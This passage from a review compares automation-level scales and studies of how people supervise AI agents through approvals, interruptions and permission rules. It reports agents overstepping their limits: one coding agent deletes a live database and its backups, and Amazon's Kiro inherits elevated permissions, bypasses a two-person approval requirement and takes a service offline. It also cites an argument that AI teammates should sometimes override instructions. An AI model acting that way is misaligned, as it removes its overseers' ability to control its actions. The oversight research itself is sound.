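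This is probably the most useful result for designers, but the evidence for it is thin. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, because the other four apparently didn't measure performance after a breakdown. Members of the team that did the meta-analysis ran both experiments. The explanation is plausible, but two experiments from one group are too few to establish that the losses always begin at this step.

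The meta-analysis also does not support the common advice to choose a medium level of automation. Losses after a breakdown tended to grow with each increase in automation, so no middle level kept the benefits without the losses.

The mixed results for situation awareness may partly depend on what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that drivers who take up other tasks while using either kind of automation have worse situation awareness than in manual driving. This fits Dekker and Woods's view that people adapt their work around automation. It also makes awareness harder to predict from the level alone, because one driver may watch the road while another answers email at the same level.

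### Few experts among the participants

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning's contribution to the 2018 exchange over levels, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the experiments used anyone else. Two of these recruited air traffic controllers and airline pilots. The other two used military personnel, one for work outside their expertise and the other for a task that was not yet anyone's job.

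| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance (tau) | Situation awareness (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel without relevant expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military personnel with partly relevant expertise | 0 | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |

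Only the pilots showed the expected benefit in routine work, and none of the three groups whose situation awareness was measured showed a loss of it. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the prediction may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence that it holds for complex work. They add that leaving these four experiments out of the meta-analysis would presumably make its results look stronger.

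The zeros are weaker evidence against the prediction than they appear. The method gives a zero whenever a difference isn't statistically significant, and experiments with experts tend to be small because experts' time is expensive. Calhoun and colleagues had only six participants, and an experiment that small would often miss a real but moderate effect. Still, people who recommend the prediction for control rooms and cockpits need to show that it works there, and four experiments with one positive result don't show that.

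### Tests in nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning drew on a series of studies in a more realistic setting, nuclear simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of what was happening. They first judged that this had probably happened in 17 of 144 cases, but after experts reviewed those cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study varied the displays, staffing and complexity, but apparently not the level of automation, so it couldn't compare a higher level with a lower one.

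The other two studies, both from 2002, did compare levels. They used software that helps operators follow written procedures, such as the steps for testing a system of pressure relief valves. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, the participants didn't have to use the software, and most of them were engineers who worked alone, whereas real operators are licensed and work in crews. The reported statistics also suggest a sample of about six people. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge the problems with the participants, but still describe them as licensed operators when comparing the study with others.

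The second and more important study is Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. Eight licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of the full control room, using a manual version of the procedures and three versions with increasing automation. They also had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

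| Measure | Effect of more automation | Lumberjack prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in dealing with the fault | No significant effect | Worse |
| Workload | No significant effect | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of whether they were out of the loop | Worse | Worse |

A person is out of the loop when they have lost track of a process that the automation is controlling. The ratings therefore agree with the prediction, but the other three measures don't. The operators also reported cooperating less well with the software as its automation increased.

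The result for situation awareness is the most surprising but also the weakest statistically. Jamieson and Skraaning report an effect size of 0.30 for it, which would be large. The measure is partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in scores associated with the automation after setting aside other factors in the analysis. But the 0.30 comes from a separate test for a steady upward trend. The overall test was borderline (p = 0.05), and its figures imply an effect size of about 0.11. The strongest effects in the experiment were the operators' complaints about high automation. The same kind of overall test gives 0.20 for their ratings of being out of the loop and 0.41 for their ratings of cooperation.

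### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment could neither confirm nor refute the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the model predicts what happens when the automation people rely on stops working or gives bad advice, but in the simulator a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software kept working. More help from working software might well make a fault in the plant easier to manage.

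The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures, as Jamieson and Skraaning state in their 2019 article. But in their 2018 contribution, what appears to be the same experiment has a score of zero for routine performance and no score for performance after a failure. This change of category suggests that the experimenters found it hard to decide whether a stuck valve during a test procedure was a failure of the automation.

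They returned to this problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they argue that researchers have no clear definition of automation failure and use three aviation events to show that a narrow definition misses important cases. This is a fair point, since a faulty sensor can cause working software to do something dangerous, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But even under a broader definition, it isn't clear that the nuclear experiment included an automation failure. The software went on helping the crew, and the valve doesn't seem to have made it act wrongly.

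The measure of situation awareness is also doubtful. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The ratings may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, and by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what it had misunderstood earlier. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that operators understood the fault better while it was happening.

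Sample size is a more serious problem for the results that showed no effect. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two versions of the software would have an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the average difference were very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. The experiment could therefore have missed a noticeable slowdown with high automation. The ratings and awareness scores seem to come from about 24 individual operators, which is better, though members of the same crew all saw the same events. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so after the first one, the crews may have been expecting a fault.

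Wickens and colleagues also complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. An operator may say that a system leaves her out of the loop, yet handle the fault just as well. She could be wrong about the effect, for example, or she could be making up for it with extra effort that wouldn't be enough for a more difficult fault. The experiment can't show which is true, but a plant manager should want to know if it's the second.

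In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and again warned designers that there is no good evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work.

That warning is reasonable, but their stronger claim in the 2019 article, that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems, goes too far. Eight crews and one kind of software are too little evidence to establish that the effect is absent. The meta-analysis is fairly good evidence that more automation tends to improve routine performance and worsen recovery in laboratory tasks done mostly by students. It doesn't establish that the same is true of experienced crews, who know their plant better and have colleagues to correct them. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is still open for real work settings.

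They also mention that aviation accident reports often point to the same causes, including loss of situation awareness. These reports are good evidence that trained professionals can lose track of automated systems, but they can't show that this happens more often at higher levels, because they don't cover flights on which the same automation prevented an accident. A better test would include many more crews, a measure of routine work, and procedure software that sometimes gives a wrong instruction.

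### The 2018 exchange

Much of this disagreement had already appeared in a March 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, opened the issue with an article on the assumptions behind levels. Kaber had helped to develop and test such scales, and he conceded that individual experiments often gave conflicting results. He called for more detail. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) later summarised his view that researchers need descriptions of how people actually respond to each level before they can build detailed frameworks for designers. He used the driving standard as an example of a scale that researchers could specify further.

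According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued for keeping levels for now because they are handy and because designers shouldn't discard them until researchers have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that waiting for a replacement makes it harder to find one. They suspect that the concept is faulty and that more detail won't fix it.

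Their best evidence on this point comes from people who tried to use levels at work. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had introduced policies with rigid levels of cockpit automation. After some experience, the airlines concluded that the features didn't fall into ordered levels, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. These cases are anecdotes, but they involve the designers and operators whom levels are supposed to help.

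Kaber cited the driving standard as a success. Jamieson and Skraaning object that it excludes automatic emergency braking, which takes over one of the driver's main tasks. They add that levels don't address some questions from their own work on nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it.

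In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that designers can still use the trade-off model, and that researchers can answer some of Kaber's concerns, though not all, by simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others. Two years later, he and his colleagues accepted that the 2014 meta-analysis had too few studies of real operators.

Sheridan conceded more when he expressed the doubts about a science of function allocation that EE World reported. He meant the levels only to describe ways of sharing a decision. On this view, a failed prediction about nuclear crews doesn't count against his scale, but a designer also can't use the scale to choose a level.

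Endsley makes the strongest claim for levels, which she regards as a key part of designing automated systems. She treats the lumberjack effect as a matter of probability, so a few experiments without it don't refute it. But she accepts that the risk depends on competing tasks, training, and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. Two control rooms with the same level of automation could therefore have very different risks. An operator who has to take over will probably do much better if the display shows each step the software has taken than if it shows only that the software is running.

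## What people do when agents ask for approval or run unattended

An autonomy level usually describes what an agent's designer expects its user to do. For example, the user at L4 in Feng and colleagues' framework is an approver, but that label doesn't indicate whether she reads the requests. Usage records and experiments with language-model agents now provide some evidence of what users actually do. Much of it is about software developers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

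### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). For its own coding agent, Claude Code, the company can follow whole sessions and see when people step in. For agents that customers build on its models, it sees only individual tool calls, such as a command or a database query, and it sampled nearly a million of these. Claude did most of the classifying because privacy constraints kept people from reading the underlying records.

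Three of the measures for Claude Code relate to autonomy. The company measures auto-approval per session, and interruptions and working time per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

- **Full auto-approval** means that the agent runs without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in over 40%.
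- **Interruption** means that the user stops the agent while it is working. Users with around 10 sessions did this in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.
- **Turn length** had a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Anthropic attributes the first two results to a change of strategy. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

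This is plausible, but the published curves average all users with a given amount of experience. They would look the same if half the experienced users approved everything automatically and never looked, while the other half approved by hand and interrupted constantly. Interruption rates within auto-approved sessions would distinguish between these explanations. Data on how often new users reject an action when the agent asks would also help, since a rejection serves much the same purpose as an interruption.

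Users at the high end of the curve may also have been more willing to delegate from the start than those at the low end. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Some of the increase may also come from people discovering the auto-approve setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

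The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the same figures, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, which is a large relative increase, but 91% of turns still go uninterrupted.

### Why a scale with one direction can't show this

On a scale with one direction, a higher level means less involvement by the user. The two measures then give opposite answers about the same group of people:

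| Measure | New users | Experienced users | What it implies about the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Higher |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Lower |

Combining approvals and interruptions into one number would require deciding how many interruptions count as much as one approval. With some weights, the number would not change as users gained experience, even if both behaviors did.

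Approving each step also lets a user prevent mistakes that an interruption may come too late to stop. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong file at step 3 of a 20-step job. A user who approves each step can refuse the deletion, while one who notices and interrupts at step 6 can prevent the other 14 steps but may have lost the file. But an interruption can give the agent information that a yes or no can't. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections.

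The agent also affects its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. A user who has turned off approvals may therefore look like an observer but act as a consultant for part of the session.

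Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before deployment can't fully describe it. This is a problem for the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which outside bodies would issue based on private tests.

Anthropic also advises against laws that require people to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The usage data don't establish this, because they show how often people interrupted, not how much harm the interruptions prevented or careful approval would have prevented. Anthropic also sells the product that such laws would slow down. Studies of what people do with approval requests better support its advice.

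### Approving without a close look

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It asked them separately about reviewing the agent's code and approving its actions, because an action can do damage that never appears in the code. For example, a command may delete data, or a file read may expose a password.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is decent evidence that care in reviewing code doesn't carry over to approving actions. But the 61% would include a developer who often approved harmless file reads without close review and studied every deletion. The answers were also self-reported by volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and implausibly fast responses.

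Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests, so this difference isn't good evidence that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

The autonomy that developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, so a product's level is probably a poor guide to how a particular person uses it. Wu and colleagues also tested a draft survey that used the five user roles, but the three participants found the roles hard and slow to interpret. The final survey replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Three people is a very small sample, but if users can't apply levels to themselves, those levels are of limited use in a survey.

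*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents working with files, found that weaknesses in user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the 80, the request was uninformative. Even a careful reader can't judge some requests from what they show. A request to run a Python set-up script, for example, looks routine and shows only the script's name, but the script can contain any code.

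These counts can't measure how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the sessions that go well. They do suggest that making approval requests more informative and sending fewer of them would address different parts of the problem.

### Approval compared with looser oversight

An experiment can test whether fewer requests lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

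The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had already let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

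| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Requiring approval for every action gave the most protection, yet participants still let through nearly three of the seven cases on average. The automated reviewer cut the requests almost by half. If fatigue were the main problem, this should have made people stricter with the remaining requests, but it did not. However, eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who faces hundreds.

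The rules did worst, mainly because people usually set them to ask for approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 settings, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. In use, the system was mostly another approval system with laxer approvals, though a designer might reasonably have described it as one where the user sets boundaries and the agent acts within them.

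It is unclear why they were laxer. The strictest participants may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive people answering the requests. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the 40% in the table includes everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test this, and participants in all three groups reported high control.

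People may have had good reasons for approving actions that Yan counts as overreach, which include anything the task didn't require. A traveller may sensibly accept $12 travel insurance she hadn't requested, for example. People also evidently distinguished between requests. Nearly everyone in all three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the group asked to approve every action let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. The experiment therefore measured how often approval kept an agent to its task, not how much attention people paid.

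The results also call for caution because nothing real was at stake and Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group's difference from the first group remained statistically reliable, but its difference from the second did not.

### Taking part in the plan or in its execution

Approval is only one way to involve people. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied when users took part. Its agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. Some of the 248 participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All worked through six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight.

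Here are the shares of correct results for three tasks and on average:

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The effect of involving people varied by task, which the averages don't show. In the currency task, the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so involving people in the execution helped, while editing the plan did not. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who edited it made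 it worse.

No single ordering of the four arrangements predicts these results. Whether it helps more to involve people in planning or in execution depends on where the agent goes wrong, which a designer often doesn't know in advance.

He and colleagues had also expected involvement to improve people's judgement of when to trust the agent, but overall it did not. The clearest case is again the currency task, where between 80% and 89% of participants who received the flawed plan and couldn't edit it said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome, though it never did. The researchers suggest that the plans were convincing because they were orderly and covered most of the request.

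However, their measure of trust probably makes people look somewhat worse than they were, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. That includes the plan for the credit card task, which led to a correct result more than 70% of the time when nobody edited it.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene in the execution, 114 did so. They reported more mental effort and less confidence than people who left the work to the agent. Many people examined the agent's work and still missed the error, so they were not just rubber-stamping it. Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so the success rates are out of date, but errors in a well-written plan may be as hard to spot as before, or harder.

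### Autonomy as the most complex task an agent completes

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead calculate autonomy from benchmark results, with no users involved. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Measure the complexity of each task.** Software groups the agent's clicks and commands into small steps with a purpose, and groups these into larger ones. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. If editing a slide's layout consists of switching the colour theme and adjusting the title fonts, its complexity is 2.
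2. **Find the success rate at each complexity.** SR(k) is the share of tasks with complexity k that the agent completes.
3. **Compare it with a threshold, H.** The agent's autonomy is the largest k for which SR(k) is at least H.

Suppose an agent has these invented success rates:

| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 91% | 84% | 76% | 82% | 58% |

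With the threshold H at 80%, the agent's autonomy is 5, and with H at 90% it is 2. The score of 5 is odd because the agent misses the 80% threshold at complexity 4. A cautious user would prefer a rule that stops at the first failure, which would give a score of 3. Wang and colleagues also require statistical confidence, which would remove some cases where an agent passes a higher complexity by chance after failing a lower one, but not all such cases are due to chance. They found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks.

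The number of steps is also a rough guide to complexity. When the researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, it rated the task from the higher level as more complex 82.6% of the time.

If a task is too complex for the agent to reach the threshold, they advise splitting it into simpler ones. This works best when somebody checks each part, because independent errors compound. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of four parts right, it gets all four right only about 66% of the time. The advice therefore brings the user back into the job between parts.

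The measure is useful for deciding what to delegate, but it measures only capability, so it would give the same result for an agent that must wait for approval before every action and one that nobody watches. People also don't seem to supervise agents in the way the measure would suggest. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks and in only 67% on highly complex ones. (Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.) The two studies define complexity differently, but the tasks that would need the most supervision according to benchmark results still seem to get the least, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

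### What two bands of autonomy hide

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied cases where things went wrong. This separate group collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, such as insufficient control, errors that nobody noticed, and actions that nobody could undo. They also put each incident into one of two bands:

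- **Low autonomy** (453 incidents): the user directs the work or takes part in it, and is involved in each contribution the agent makes.
- **High autonomy** (242 incidents): the agent leads, and the user only delegates the task, approves what the agent proposes, or observes what it has done.

The high band combines arrangements that most other scales separate. The researchers acknowledge that it includes both a user who approves a plan before the agent starts and one who sees only a summary afterwards. In one of their incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A summary would have come too late to prevent the loss, but requiring the user to approve a plan might have prevented it if the plan mentioned the deletion and the user read it.

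In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these were in the high band. We can't tell from the band how many of the 54 involved a user who had approved a plan, or whether approving plans helps, though a reader might take the count to mean that high autonomy removes the chance to intervene.

Two coders working separately agreed almost perfectly on the bands (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.95). This shows that the bands are easy to apply, partly because they are broad. Using only two was reasonable because incident reports rarely describe approval requirements consistently enough to support more.

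All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both bands. Wang and colleagues infer that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures "rather than whether it produces one". The counts don't support this, because nobody knows how many uses produced them. If the low-autonomy incidents came from 100 million uses and the high-autonomy ones from 10 million, the rates would be about 4.5 and 24 incidents per million uses, and lowering autonomy would look very worthwhile. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy ones in the later years, so some of the differences may be due to newer products.

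The individual cases are better evidence than the totals, especially of how an approval requirement can fail in practice. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems. According to the researchers, its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, bypassed the approval requirement, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Someone rating this arrangement from Amazon's policy would have recorded a human approval that didn't happen.

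Wang and colleagues point out that neither database records an agent's autonomy level, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. With that information, researchers could distinguish users who approved a plan from users who received a summary.

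## One coding agent placed on six scales, and descriptions with several dimensions

An autonomy level in an incident database would be useful only if the database also named the scale, because the same agent can be in the middle of one scale and at the top of another. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault that charges some customers tax twice. The agent works as follows:

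- It starts only when she gives it a request.
- It plans the repair, edits files, and writes and runs tests without asking. It does all this in a sandbox that contains a copy of the shop's code.
- Her screen shows each edit and command after the agent has made it.
- It asks before publishing the repair to the live shop, and the publishing system refuses any change she hasn't approved.
- She can interrupt it at any time and give it new instructions.

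### Six placements

The placements in this table are the author's own interpretations of the scales, and another rater could reasonably place the agent one level higher or lower on some of them.

| Scale | What it rates | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (2000 list) | One decision | 7 for an edit, 5 for publishing | The agent edits first and reports afterwards, but publishes only with approval |
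| Four-stage model | Each stage of processing | High at every stage, except a middling level for choosing to publish | The developer takes part only in the decision to publish |
| *Levels of AGI*, autonomy table | The AI's role | 4, expert | The agent drives the work and she guides it |
| Five user roles | The user's role in a whole job | L4, approver | The agent plans alone and asks only before a consequential action |
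| AL0 to AL5 | How people and AI do one task | AL4 | The agent does most of the repair from a short request, and she supervises and approves |
| Mitchell and colleagues' scale | Control of the program | Top level, fully autonomous | The agent writes and runs new code |

The three 4s measure different things, so they can change separately. If the developer starts watching every edit and dictating corrections, the repair drops to AL3, because that scale rates how people actually do the task. On the *Levels of AGI* scale, she and the agent now look more like collaborators, which is level 3. Her user role stays at L4, because that scale rates how the agent is designed to involve her, and the design hasn't changed.

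The agent gets two ratings on the ten-level scale because editing and publishing are separate decisions. In the four-stage model, only the level for choosing an action differs between them, since in both cases the agent gathers the information, analyses it and carries out the action. The L4 rating doesn't show that most of the agent's decisions need no approval.

The developer's ability to interrupt has little effect on the placements. It doesn't put the agent at level 6 of the ten-level scale, because level 6 guarantees her time to veto an action before it happens. Here, an edit may be finished before she reacts. On the scale of user roles, pausing and redirecting an agent is typical of L3, where the user is a consultant. The agent combines L4 planning with an L3 control, so a rater who cared most about the control could choose L3.

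Mitchell and colleagues' scale differs most from the others. They say its higher levels correspond to both less user input and less code written by the agent's developers. The two don't coincide here, because the model can write any code but needs a person's approval to publish it. Under their narrower definition of full autonomy, the sandbox and the publishing system would keep this agent out of the top level.

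### Turning off the approval

Now suppose the developer turns off the approval requirement and changes nothing else, so the agent publishes as soon as its tests pass.

| Scale | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | 7 for an edit, 5 for publishing | 7 for both |
| Four-stage model | Middling for choosing to publish | High at every stage |
| *Levels of AGI*, autonomy table | 4 | 4, or 5 if she also stops guiding the agent |
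| Five user roles | L4 | Roughly L5, though she can still redirect the agent |
| AL0 to AL5 | AL4 | AL4, or AL5 if she also stops checking the results |
| Mitchell and colleagues' scale | Top level | Top level |

This is a serious change for the shop, because a bad repair can now reach customers before anyone has seen it. A company that used only Mitchell and colleagues' scale would see no change in level. One that used AL0 to AL5 might not see one either, because the developer may keep supervising after each repair is live. The ten levels, the four-stage model and the user roles all show the change, because they depend directly on who permits an action.

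### A profile with four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the single level with a profile that rates an agent from 0 to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people.

The efficacy rating depends on the agent's impact and its environment. Impact can be observation only, minor, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent that only observes gets E.0 in every environment. Otherwise, the rating starts at E.1 for minor impact in a simulated environment and rises by one with each step up in impact and each step from simulated to mediated to physical. Minor impact in a physical environment and intermediate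 impact in a mediated one therefore both get E.3.

Here is the coding agent's profile, again in the author's own ratings:

| Dimension | With approval | Reason | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | It does most tasks alone but needs input on a critical decision | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.3 | It can make lasting changes to the shop, but only through a person | No clear place |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | It can balance and sequence many sub-goals | GC.4 |
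| Generality | G.2 | It handles a family of related software tasks | G.2 |

Efficacy has no clear place in the last column. The environment is no longer mediated, because nobody now stands between the agent and the live shop, but it isn't physical either, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a physical environment by tangible objects. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3, while noting that it can also act more directly by calling other software. A separate column for live digital systems would probably fix this.

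The example also shows that the dimensions overlap. Requiring approval lowers the autonomy rating and also makes the environment "mediated", which can lower the efficacy rating. Adding up the four ratings would therefore count the same approval twice.

The profile is mainly useful because it separates agents that a single autonomy level would group together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, but AlphaGo is at E.1 because it can affect only a game of Go. A profile can also support rules about combinations of properties. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and those capabilities are robustly aligned with what people want. Such a rule is more precise than a ban on one level, though harder to enforce.

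The drawback is that profiles have no natural order. A Waymo self-driving car has higher ratings than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for autonomy and efficacy but a lower one for generality, so neither is "more of an agent". Six ratings on each of four dimensions make 1,296 possible profiles, which a regulator would have to group. Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to use. Lassiter and Bent organise their compendium around five, including learning and temporal coherence (staying consistent across memory, context and intent), which the profile doesn't include.

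The profile doesn't answer the objection from coactive design that levels leave out how people and machines support each other. The agent could ask only "Publish the tax fix?" and offer a yes or no. Or it could also show the changed lines and the test results, and warn that it was unsure how to treat gift cards. The developer is much more likely to catch a mistake with the second request, but the profile is the same for both.

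### Two scales adapted from driving

The profile's autonomy scale adapts the driving levels. At A.2, the person must stay engaged and ready to take control, like a driver at level 2. A.4 keeps the idea of limited operating conditions. But A.3 leaves out the request to take over that defines level 3 in cars, and describes an agent that depends on people for critical decisions.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI teammates should sometimes override instructions. It adapts the same levels but keeps the handover. An L2 agent works alone on well-defined sub-tasks. An L3 agent also decides when to return control to a person, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

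The coding agent is at A.3 in the profile but probably at L2 on Mirsky's scale. It asks for approval at a fixed point in every job, whether or not the repair is beyond its abilities. To reach L3, it would have to recognise when a repair was beyond its abilities and say so. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this criterion to real agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files, and places them at L2 because they couldn't reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. Here too the scales measure different things, since an approval requirement is enough for A.3 but Mirsky's L3 requires an ability that no setting can guarantee.

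### Scoring the code instead of the agent

A profile depends on judgements about what an agent will do. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, look for more definite evidence in the software that runs the agent, without running it. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for AI agents, and scored five attributes:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
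|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
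| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Actions and environment make up the agent's impact, and the other three attributes make up people's oversight of it. Some scores depend on a single line of code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which makes the code harder to review. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for never consulting the user.

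Code inspection is cheap and safe, and an outside body could apply it to many agents. Cihon and colleagues used it to find that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so the makers of a framework may affect the autonomy of thousands of agents built by other people. Composio was an exception and consistently ran code outside the protective container. That choice would not change an agent's rating under either the five user roles or AL0 to AL5.

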